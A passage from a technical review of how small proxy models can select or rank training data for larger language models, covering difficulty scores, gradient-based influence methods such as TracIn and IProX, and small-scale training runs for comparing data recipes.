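Likelihood predicted these differences poorly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the solutions that gave the highest score after training had an average loss per token of 0.65. Training on the most likely solutions, which had a loss of 0.55, gave a score 4.4 points lower, and training on those from GPT-OSS-20B, which had a loss of 1.36, gave a score 9.3 points lower. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, "unlikely" meant the least likely solution that two teachers had produced. With a wider range of teachers, the least likely solution may be far too unfamiliar to the model to be useful.

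Yang and colleagues propose that a good solution should surprise the student but still use words the student considers plausible. Their rank-surprisal ratio measures this for a whole solution:

ratio = (sum of the tokens' ranks) / (sum of the tokens' surprisals)

A token's rank is its position when the student orders all possible next tokens by probability, with ranks above 100 counted as 100. Its surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. Lower ratios are better. Three tokens show why:

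| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank divided by surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Surprising but plausible | 0.1 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| Strange | 0.001 | 60 | 6.9 | 8.7 |

The student can learn little from the expected token and would be very unlikely to write the strange one, so both get high ratios. Dividing the sums instead of averaging the tokens' separate ratios keeps the many expected tokens in a solution from dominating the result.

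Across the 11 sets of solutions, the ratio's rank correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal, the quantity GRAPE uses. Each student's correlation is based on only 11 sets. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50 reduces the correlation to 0.70. A rule that needs no language model, based on a solution's length and how often it uses words such as "check" and "perhaps", reached 0.65.

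A stricter test is to choose one solution per problem from the 33 the teachers wrote (three each). The table gives the students' average scores after training on the chosen solutions. The last column gives the score with the best single teacher. A developer could identify that teacher only by training on each teacher's solutions.

| Student | Random | Most likely | Length and word rule | Rank-surprisal ratio | Best single teacher |
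| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

Selecting examples by the ratio beat random selection by 6 to 8 points for every student, from 3 to 14 billion parameters. This is among the best results for any difficulty score on reasoning data. However, each student's ratios were calculated using that same student, so the experiments don't show whether a 3B model's ratios would pick good solutions for a 14B one. There is reason to doubt it, since the ratio is meant to depend on how plausible a solution is to a particular student.

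A proxy would save a moderate amount of GPU time. Scoring 5,000 solutions takes about one GPU-hour, so scoring all 33 solutions to every problem would take about 33 GPU-hours. Training the 14B student takes about 48 GPU-hours.

### Scoring only the beginning of a solution

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, reduce the computation needed for scoring in another way. They argue that the average loss over a long solution is a poor measure of its difficulty, because it mostly reflects routine wording and differences of style. But the start of a solution usually restates the problem and picks out what matters, and a model that understands the problem poorly should find this part hard to predict.

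The method first adds random noise to the model's parameters until its loss is two to three times as high, because a pretrained model may have memorised some hard examples, which would make them look easy. It then measures the noisy model's loss on the first 100 tokens of each solution and drops the group of examples with lower losses. Finally, it picks a varied subset of the rest, using losses on the first 1,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did up to 1.7% better when trained on the selected medical and mathematical solutions than with other selection methods.

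Jin and colleagues checked the score against difficulty ratings from another language model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, and found that it tracked them better than the solution's length did. This is weak support, because a language model's difficulty ratings can be almost unrelated to what models find hard, as GPT-4o's were in Wu and colleagues' study. The training results are better evidence, but the gains are small.

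The main experiments used students of nearly the same size, so they don't test whether a small model's early losses would work for a much larger student. If 100 tokens are enough, though, there is less need for a small scorer. Some solutions run to 91,000 tokens, and a target model could score the first 100 with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to read them in full. The second step takes more compute. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, points out that it first requires training on a large set of complete solutions, which the developer still has to generate.

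### A direct test on preference data

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested a small model's difficulty ranking on a larger one, using preference data instead of worked solutions. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the better response more probable relative to the other.

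To measure difficulty, Gao and colleagues trained a model on half of the data and calculated its loss on the other half. They did this for both halves of three random splits and averaged the results. A high loss means that the model couldn't predict which response was better from what it had learned on other examples. For four models and two data sets, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% produced better responses than training on everything, according to a model that judged them.

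Labelling errors don't seem to be the main reason for the fall in performance. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the hardest 40% of examples did not restore performance, and changing the learning rate didn't help either. Some of the very hardest examples look mislabelled, but many examples near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels and needed skills such as long arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino.

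Gao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 examples, going from easy to hard, and estimated where performance peaked. The 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, the 7B model with the easiest 71% and the 14B model with the easiest 81%. Examples that were easy for the small models were mostly easy for the large ones too. This is partly because the large models' "easy" groups are so big. The 14B model's group contains 81% of the data, so it would include about 81% of the 3B model's easy examples by chance.

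As with pass rates, two models can rank the data in the same way and still need different cut-offs. A developer who applied the 3B model's cut-off to the 14B model would discard about 1,200 examples that the larger model could use.

In the direct test, a 7B model trained on examples in the order of difficulty given by 3B models. It improved, though slightly less than with an order based on models of its own size. The smaller models' ranking was therefore almost as useful here, but the 7B model was only about twice their size.

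The benefit may not extend to reasoning. Gao and colleagues trained four models on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a larger preference set, and all four scored lower on GSM8K than after training on the full set. Three lost between 0.8 and 6 points, and Mistral-7B fell from 30.4 to 14.5. The researchers say this happened because mathematical examples tend to be among the difficult ones that the filter removes, and because Mistral-7B often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. When they kept 60% of the data, Mistral-7B scored 28.6. The best cut-off for conversation can therefore be too strict for mathematics, even with the same model and ranking.

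## Agreement on which examples change a model's behaviour

Difficulty scores and pass rates describe an example by itself. They don't predict how training on it will change the model's answers to other questions, which is what a developer with a particular task in mind wants to know. Influence measures this more directly, as how much training on one example changes a model's loss on another.

### Influence and the TracIn score

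To measure influence exactly, a developer would have to train the model with and without each candidate example. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates it from gradients instead. When the parameters θ change slightly, the loss L on a test example *z*' changes by about

change in L(*z*') ≈ ∇L(*z*'; θ) · (change in θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, and the dot is an inner product (multiply matching components and add the results). A basic training step on an example *z* moves the parameters against that example's gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

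change in θ = -η × ∇L(*z*; θ)

Putting the second formula into the first shows that the step lowers the test loss by about η times the inner product of the two gradients. TracIn adds this up over checkpoints *t* saved during training:

TracIn(*z*, *z*') = sum over *t* of η_t × (∇L(*z*; θ_t) · ∇L(*z*'; θ_t))

Training on *z* should lower the loss on *z*' if the score is positive and raise it if the score is negative. The table shows a model with two parameters, two checkpoints and a learning rate of 0.1.

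| | Gradient at checkpoint 1 | Gradient at checkpoint 2 | TracIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test question | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | |
| Example A | (2, -1) | (1, 0) | 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 0.1 |
| Example B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4 |

At checkpoint 1, example A has the longer gradient, so a step on A changes the model more than a step on B. But A's gradient is at right angles to the test question's, so the step has almost no effect on the model's loss on that question.

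*LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) adapts TracIn to instruction tuning. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so TracIn's score favours them. LESS corrects for this by comparing only the directions of the gradients. It also accounts for Adam, the training algorithm most developers use, which rescales each parameter's step. Computing the gradients of LLaMA2-7B for a pool of about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one GPU.

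### Why similar losses do not mean similar influence

Two models can have the same loss on every example and still differ in which examples influence them most. Suppose the second parameter in the table is zero at checkpoint 1. Deleting it changes none of the model's predictions, so every loss stays the same. But training can no longer change that parameter, so only the first component of each gradient is left. The inner product with the test question becomes 2 for A and 1 for B, instead of 0 and 3, which reverses their ranking: A is above B for the smaller model but below it for the full model.

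*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, by Chen, Qi and colleagues, reports a similar effect in a four-layer network trained on an artificial classification task. The researchers compressed the network by using singular value decomposition (SVD) to split each layer's table of weights into components, then dropping the smallest. With mild compression, the loss stayed fairly stable, but the rank correlation between the compressed network's influence scores and the original's fell much faster.

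This is a toy network, and developers usually train their small models separately instead of compressing large ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B would agree on which examples are most influential just because their perplexities are correlated.

### Deriving a proxy from the target

Chen and colleagues' remedy, IProX, builds the proxy out of the target model. It relies on the fact that, within one layer, the influence of one example on another is the similarity of their inputs to the layer multiplied by the similarity of their error signals (how the loss responds to the layer's outputs). The method has four steps:

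1. Fine-tune the target briefly on a random 5% of the data.
2. Run a small sample of examples through it and record each layer's inputs and error signals.
3. Compress each layer, giving more weight to the directions in which inputs are large or the loss is sensitive.
4. Train the compressed model so that its gradients match the target's, while keeping its output probabilities close to the target's as well.

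In the third step, the method looks for compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

‖ C_δ^(1/2) (W - Ŵ) C_h^(1/2) ‖²

where W is the original table of weights, C_h summarises the layer's inputs and C_δ its error signals. Ordinary SVD minimises the same expression without the two C terms. The result is a pair of thin tables in place of each large one. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, for example, becomes one of 1,000 by 150 and one of 150 by 1,000, which cuts a million parameters to 300,000. The developer can choose the middle number freely and so make a proxy of almost any size.

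Chen and colleagues used TracIn to select 5% of the Dolly dataset for each of four target models. The table gives each target model's average score on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, a test of question answering in nine languages. Each cell also gives the size of the model that selected the data.

| Target | Selected by the target | Off-the-shelf proxy | Smallest derived proxy | Largest derived proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
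| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1 (3B) | 47.4 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 (4B) | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 (4B) | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.2 (7B) | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

The derived proxies did better than the off-the-shelf ones for every target. The derived proxy was smaller than the off-the-shelf one only for Qwen3-4B, where it led by 0.4 points. For Qwen2-7B, the smallest derived proxy had more than twice as many parameters as the off-the-shelf one, so size could explain some of its lead.

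The comparison also has no random-selection baseline, so it can't show how much of the benefit of selection each proxy keeps. For three of the four targets, selection by the largest derived proxy gave a better result than selection by the target itself.

The derived proxies save a moderate amount of time. Influence scoring took about 90 minutes with Llama-3.2-3B, 40 with the 1B model, and 43 to 51 with the proxies, including the time to build them. The proxies can't be much smaller than the target, because quality drops sharply under extreme compression. Developers also can't use the method to choose the target's pretraining data, because they need the finished target to build the proxies.

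Developers can also save compute without a proxy. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, computed the target's gradients for only 4,096 "landmark" examples out of 200,000. They estimated influence for the rest by treating each example as a mixture of landmarks. Existing text representations correlated only weakly with the true gradients, so they designed a new one, based on the target's first four layers, to find the mixtures. With Llama 2 7B, the selected data beat random data by an average of 2.3 points on six tests, compared with 1.9 for RDS+, and selection took less than a third of the compute that RDS+ used.

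### Tests with ready-made proxies

Xia and colleagues derived a condition for influence scores to carry over from one model to another: the inner products between examples' gradients must be roughly the same in both. They tested transfer by using LLaMA2-7B to select 5% of their data pool for a larger LLaMA2 model and for Mistral-7B, which comes from another developer. The scores below are averages over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH.

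| Target | Random 5% | Selected by LLaMA2-7B | Selected by the target | All data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-13B | 51.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 57.0 |

LLaMA2-7B's selection was as good as the target's own in both cases. The two selections matched less closely on individual tests. On MMLU, Mistral-7B scored 60.0 with random data, 60.6 with LLaMA2-7B's selection and 61.8 with its own.

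In further tests, Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters, selected useful data for larger Pythia models even though it couldn't do the tasks itself. This fits the idea behind influence, since a model's gradients can show which examples are related even when its answers are wrong.

*SPICE*, by Chang, Zhang and colleagues, selects examples one at a time, without matching them to sample questions. It favours examples whose gradients point in directions the selection doesn't yet cover and penalises those whose gradients point against the selection's average. The table shows average scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a programming test) when different proxies selected 10% of the data.

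| Target | No fine-tuning | Proxy: LLaMA2-7B | Proxy: Qwen2-0.5B | Proxy: Qwen2-7B | All data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 29.8 | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 62.0 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 22.2 | 24.1 | 23.6 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 50.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.1 |

Qwen2-7B averaged 64.7 when trained on a random 10% of the data. Data selected by Qwen2-0.5B produced about 90% of the gain over that baseline that Qwen2-7B's own selection did. Data selected by LLaMA2-7B, which has 14 times as many parameters as Qwen2-0.5B, produced a little over half. Proxies from the other family also worked poorly for LLaMA2-7B, which scored 23.6 with random data and no higher with data selected by either Qwen proxy.

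The results for the largest models are harder to interpret. Qwen2-0.5B, which is 144 times smaller than Qwen2-72B, selected data for it nearly as well as Qwen2-7B did. But fine-tuning on any of these data sets raised Qwen2-72B's average by less than a point, so there was little to gain from selecting well. For LLaMA2-70B, the two Qwen proxies did better than the LLaMA one, whose selection left the model no better than without fine-tuning. That half-point gap could easily be chance, because a single one of HumanEval's 164 problems changes these averages by 0.2 points.

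### Whether shared ancestry matters more than size

The SPICE results for 7-billion-parameter targets suggest that it does. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, a later study of gradient-based selection, points the same way.

According to the 2026 paper, Mistral-7B answered 39.7% of GSM8K questions correctly after training on data selected using Qwen3-4B's gradients, compared with 42.7% after training on random data. The paper's explanation is that the selection reflected Qwen3-4B's preferences, including the lengths of the examples. The result comes from a single selection, and the gap is about 40 of 1,319 questions.

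Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, directly compared influence rankings across four models. For each model, they ranked 64,000 training examples by their influence on whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions, which resemble TracIn but also account for the curvature of the loss. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. No other pair of models agreed as closely.

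Models from different families sometimes disagreed on the direction of an example's effect. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of the examples at the bottom of Gemma-3-4B's ranking were at the top of another model's. Selecting by Gemma's scores would discard examples that score among the most helpful for the other model.

Even so, OLMo2-1B's ranking was useful for the other three models, two of them from other families. When Luo and colleagues replaced the responses in the examples it ranked highest or lowest with refusals, the models' behaviour generally changed much more than when they did the same to random examples. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, whichever model was trained. Data selection works by keeping and dropping examples, so a proxy could reproduce the target's influence ranking and still be of little use for selecting data.

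A proxy made from the target's own weights can still select data less well than a separately trained model. Chen and colleagues also made a proxy for Llama-3.2-3B by keeping some of its layers and removing the rest. The data it selected gave an average of 46.2, compared with 47.4 for the separately trained 1B model. A 1.8-billion-parameter IProX proxy, which also inherited its weights from the target, gave 46.5 when the researchers left out the step that matches its gradients to the target's. The weights of both proxies had lost some of what determines influence.

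The stage of training matters too. When Xia and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B's gradients from before any fine-tuning to select its own training data, the average score was 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random data. After a short warm-up on 5% of the pool, the average rose to 49.3. Part of the gap may come from the simpler formula they had to use without the warm-up. A proxy from the right family can therefore still select badly if the developer skips the warm-up.

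On this evidence, a small model from the target's family is a safer choice than a larger one from another family, but the success with Mistral-7B shows that family isn't decisive. None of these studies varies family and size separately while holding the models' training data and ability fixed.

Subliminal learning is a hard case for any proxy. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on number sequences written by a model with that trait, although nothing in the numbers refers to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set. The same kind of data can therefore change one model but not another.

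## Ranking whole data sets with small training runs

A developer can train the same small model on each candidate data set, compare the results by loss on held-out text or by test scores, and train the large model on the data set that gave the best results. This method compares whole data sets rather than estimating the influence of single examples.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Developers usually increase both together, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a hundredth of the compute. A developer could therefore compare ten data sets using about a tenth of the compute of one full-size run.

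### Decision accuracy

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of data sets that small training runs rank in the same order as large runs do. Suppose a developer has four data sets and, unusually, can afford to train both a small and a large model on each.

| Data set | Small model's score | Large model's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 41 | 62 |
| B | 44 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 57 |
| D | 38 | 50 |

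Four data sets make six pairs. The small runs get one pair wrong, A and B, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%. Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the decision accuracy minus 1, which here is 0.67.

In this example, the one mistake leads the developer to train the large model on B and lose 2 points. If the small runs had swapped C and D instead, decision accuracy would still be 83% but the developer would lose nothing. Regret measures this loss as the gap between the best data set and the best one the developer tries at full size. Here it is 2 points if the developer tries only the data set that the small runs rank first, and zero if the developer tries their top two.

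### Very different data sets

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested whether changing the training data affects small and large models alike. It used ten training distributions, six each drawn from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and four produced by data selection methods. The largest model had 760 million parameters, and the smaller proxy models had 40 million or more. Each model's training tokens were proportional to its size, so a proxy with 57 million parameters took 175 times less compute than the largest model, and one with 40 million took 370 times less.

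They then measured every model's loss on six test sets and, for each test set, correlated the proxy's losses with the large model's across the ten distributions. The correlations were generally high at 175 times less compute. Agreement was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, most clearly for the 40-million-parameter proxy. That proxy still agreed well with the large model on the other four test sets.

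Ten distributions is a small sample, and these ten differ a lot from one another. A model trained only on Wikipedia and one trained on general web text will have quite different losses on most tests, whatever the models' size. Developers more often choose between two versions of the same web data, which is a harder comparison.

Some proxies did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, yet their average losses still correlated highly with the large model's. These averages hid some disagreement. When Khaddaj and colleagues looked at one test example at a time, the proxy's loss tracked the large model's on the great majority of HellaSwag examples but on a smaller share of SQuAD examples.

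The same team also tested proxies on the finer problem of valuing single training examples. They used datamodels, which predict a model's loss on a test example *z* by adding up a fixed contribution from every training example in the set *D*:

predicted loss on *z* = sum over *i* in *D* of τ_i(*z*)

Khaddaj and colleagues checked each datamodel by training image classifiers on random subsets of the data and computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 for datamodels built from the largest network and at least 0.19 for those built from proxy networks up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller. Even 0.21 is a low correlation, which Khaddaj and colleagues attribute to weak estimation methods and randomness in training. They warn that better methods might depend more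 on the proxy's size.

In a language modelling experiment, datamodels from proxies of 125 to 760 million parameters were used to select pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy's selection beat random data on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The full benefit held until the proxy used 4 times less compute than the target, at about half the target's size. Proxies could compare ten very different distributions with 175 times less compute, but choosing among millions of similar documents probably requires much closer agreement between proxy and target.

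### Similar data sets

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ran a larger test with data recipes closer to the ones developers choose between in practice. Their 25 recipes include several well-known web collections, versions with stricter or looser quality filters, mixtures of two collections in different proportions, and versions without code or Reddit posts. They trained models of 14 sizes on every recipe, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. This took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours, because measuring how often small runs give the right ranking requires doing the large runs too.

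Magnusson and colleagues ranked the 25 recipes by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests. This ranking put about 80% of the 300 pairs of recipes in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did, and the other 60 or so in the wrong order. Each small run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, so small runs on all 25 recipes take a little over half the compute of one large run.

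Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. With the same compute, a complete run of a small model and the first part of a run of a larger one gave similar accuracy.

The tests differed widely in how early they became predictable:

- Small runs could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. MMLU was also predictable early.
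- On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, decision accuracy stayed flat up to some threshold of compute and then rose.
- SocialIQA, on social situations, followed the same pattern but remained hard to predict at every size.
- On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, small runs were useless. Only unfinished runs of the target model itself did better than guessing.

### Noise and how to score a small model

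Noise is part of the reason some tests are more predictable than others. Two runs on the same recipe with different seeds give different scores, and even at 1 billion parameters the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some recipes. With that much noise, if two recipes were each run once, one that is truly 1 point better would score lower than the other about 36% of the time. A test is therefore predictable if its noise is low, as with MMLU, or if the recipes' scores on it are far apart, as with ARC Easy.

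Small training runs can also predict full-scale rankings outside language models. Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, used scaled-down runs to rank 14 proposed changes to one of Meta's recommendation models. The rank correlation with full-scale results was 0.76 across all 14 changes and 1 across the six whose effects were larger than the variation between repeated runs.

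Developers can reduce the problem by scoring small models on the average probability they give the right answer, instead of on accuracy. Accuracy counts only whether the right answer gets the highest probability. If a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% after training on one recipe and 20% after training on another, but prefers a wrong answer both times, the average probability rises while its accuracy stays the same. Magnusson and colleagues found that small runs scored by probability could predict the target's accuracy on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests with a decision accuracy above 80%, using 0.01% of the target's compute (about what a complete run of a 10-million-parameter model takes). On the programming tests, predictions based on small models' accuracy had been no better than guessing. On two mathematics tests, predictions based on either measure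 stayed close to chance.

Adding up the probabilities of all the answer options, right and wrong, worked about as well. This suggests that the measure partly reflects how much text on the test's subject a model has seen, not only whether it can pick out the right answer. Plain accuracy tended to predict better than this measure once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target's compute.

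### Recipes that overtake others

A recipe can start behind another and overtake it as models grow. Developers can't see this coming from runs at a single size. They can try to predict it by training models of several sizes on each recipe and fitting a curve. Magnusson and colleagues did this in two steps, from compute *C* to loss *L* and from loss to accuracy:

*L*(*C*) = *A* / *C*^α + *E*

accuracy(*L*) = *a* / (1 + exp(-*k*(*L* - *L*_0))) + *b*

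Every letter except *C* and *L* stands for a number fitted separately for each recipe. None of the eight versions tried gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size.

One reading is that recipes rarely overtake each other. Magnusson and colleagues point out that a decision accuracy of 80% limits how often this can happen. But they also saw the recipes' curves cross frequently, and found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. The fitted curves could equally have been too noisy to predict the crossings that did happen.

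### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

All the models of one size in DataDecide used the same training settings. Wang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison for a developer, who needs to know which data set gives the best model after tuning. Engineers tune the settings for their chosen data set before a full-scale run, and the best settings differ between data sets.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, matters most. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version with more repetitive documents removed. The original gave lower loss and higher test scores at one common learning rate, but the stricter version was better on both at a slightly higher rate. In another comparison, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on six mixtures of the same web data. The mixture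 with 70% higher-ranked text looked best at a learning rate of 3 × 10^-3, but when each mixture used its own best rate, the 70% mixture's loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of the 50% mixture.

A single training step shows why this can happen. Let *g* be the gradient of the training loss on some data set and *v* the gradient of the validation loss. Let *H* be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the validation loss curves. If the parameters change by a small amount *d*, Taylor's formula gives

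change in validation loss ≈ *v* · *d* + ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd*

As in TracIn, a training step sets *d* = -η*g*, so

change in validation loss ≈ -η × *a* + (η²/2) × *b*, where *a* = *v* · *g* and *b* = *g*ᵀ*Hg*

The alignment *a*, the inner product that TracIn adds up, gives the expected gain. The curvature term *b* measures how much of that gain the step loses by going too far. It depends on η², so it hardly matters at small learning rates and can dominate at large ones. If data set 1 has both the better alignment and the higher curvature, it comes out ahead only while

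η < 2(*a*_1 - *a*_2) / (*b*_1 - *b*_2)

Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 200 for data set 1, and *a* = 2 and *b* = 100 for data set 2. The ranking then reverses at a learning rate of 0.02:

| Learning rate | Change in loss, data set 1 | Change in loss, data set 2 | Better data set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | -0.0029 | -0.0020 | 1 |
| 0.01 | -0.020 | -0.015 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0 | -0.015 | 2 |
| Best for each (0.015 and 0.02) | -0.0225 | -0.020 | 1 |

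Data sets with nearly equal alignment need the smallest learning rates, because the formula's numerator shrinks as their alignments get closer. Real training uses random batches, which add a noise term that also grows with η² but shrinks as batches get larger.

### Training proxies with a very small learning rate

Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the proxies at a much lower learning rate than usual, so that the ranking depends on alignment. They tested this on 23 recipes: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile (a public collection of 22 kinds of text), three web collections, six mixtures of higher- and lower-ranked web text, and four versions of DCLM with different rules for removing repetition. They tuned the target models' learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe, using a grid search. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. The table gives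 the rank correlation between the proxies' losses and those of the tuned targets.

| Proxy | Proxy's learning rate | Target | Rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (125M), OPT-125M | 3 × 10^-4 (usual) | GPT-2 Large (774M) | below 0.75 |
| Pythia-70M | 10^-3 (usual) | GPT-2 Large (774M) | below 0.75 |
| All three | below 10^-4 | GPT-2 Large (774M) | above 0.92 |
| GPT-2 (125M) | 10^-5 | Pythia-1B | above 0.95 |

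The last result used a learning rate of 10^-5, although the accompanying plot shows the two rankings at 10^-6. Wang and colleagues also used 10^-6 to show that a small model's losses at a tiny learning rate correlate strongly with the same model's losses after full tuning. They recommend rates between 10^-6 and 10^-5, which are 10 to 100 times lower than usual. At much lower rates, rounding errors start to wipe out the updates.

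The results at the usual rates are closer to DataDecide's than they look. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, the usual rates' rho of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, nearly the same as the 80% that DataDecide calls a strong baseline. The low rate's rho of 0.92 corresponds to about 88%, so using the low rate would prevent nearly half of the wrong decisions.

At the usual learning rates, a developer who trained full-size models on only the proxy's top few data sets could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available. On some individual kinds of text, the correlation at those rates was close to zero or negative.

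Low learning rates also made results vary less between random seeds, and the ranking settled early. With Pythia-70M, stopping after 27% of the training steps still gave a rho above 0.95. The batch size and weight decay of the proxies made little difference as long as the learning rate was small.

### Why a low learning rate might work

Wang and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring alignment over the first 2,000 steps. At small learning rates, the recipes' alignment scores on the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and on GPT-2 Large had a correlation above 0.98. The small model's alignment scores also predicted the tuned large model's losses with a rho of about 0.88, even at high learning rates, where the rho for the small model's own losses had fallen below 0.4. This is good evidence that alignment is what carries over from small models to large ones.

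The one-step formula shows why rankings are stable at low learning rates, but not why they should match the rankings after tuning. With each data set at its own best learning rate, the loss falls by *a*²/(2*b*), which still depends on curvature. If *b* were 300 instead of 200 for data set 1 in the table above, its best result would be -0.015, and data set 2 would rank higher after tuning, although data set 1 would still rank higher at a small learning rate.

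Wang and colleagues prove that a random-feature model ranks two data sets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would, if it is wide enough and its learning rate is small enough. Random-feature models are wide networks that train only their last layer. The proof also assumes that training lasts long enough for the model to get close to its best solution. Language models trained at a learning rate of 10^-6 stop far short of that, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

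The setup of those experiments favoured the method. Alignment measures how closely the training data resemble the validation data, which here came from the Pile. Ten of the 23 recipes were mixtures of the Pile's sources, which may have been easy to tell apart from web collections at any model size. A developer whose validation text doesn't represent the model's eventual uses would get a stable but wrong ranking. The targets also had at most 1 billion parameters, only 6 to 14 times as many as the proxies, so the method remains untested at the sizes where developers would most want it.

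### Rankings that change as training gets longer

Small training runs usually use both a smaller model and fewer tokens. In the studies by Khaddaj et al. and Magnusson et al., the number of tokens grew with the number of parameters, so their results can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of training length.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, give an example in which the length of the training run alone reverses a ranking. They tracked the validation loss for two sources from the Pile, code from GitHub and emails from the company Enron. The emails had the lower loss at first, but their loss began to rise after about 0.5 billion tokens, while GitHub's kept falling. The two crossed at about 0.95 billion tokens, so a run that stopped before then would have ranked the sources in the opposite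 order to a longer run. The Enron collection is only 1.76 GiB, very roughly half a billion tokens, so its loss may have risen because training had started to repeat the same emails.

Several methods for setting the proportions of different sources assume that rankings from small training runs hold for larger ones. Yuan and colleagues used six methods to set proportions, then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 13 tests. They did this with 17 sources and again with only GitHub and Enron.

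| Method | Main assumption | 17 sources | GitHub and Enron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportions set by hand | None | 45.8 | 37.7 |
| RegMix | Rankings stay the same | 48.2 | 33.2 |
| MDE | Rankings stay the same | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| AutoScale | Losses follow a fitted curve | 46.2 | 35.5 |
| DoReMi | None | 47.9 | 38.2 |
| ByDoRe (their own) | None | 48.5 | 38.4 |

RegMix was nearly as good as the best method with 17 sources, but it was the worst with the two awkward ones. In the latter case, its model did no better than guessing on SciQ, a science test on which the model trained with hand-set proportions scored 56%.

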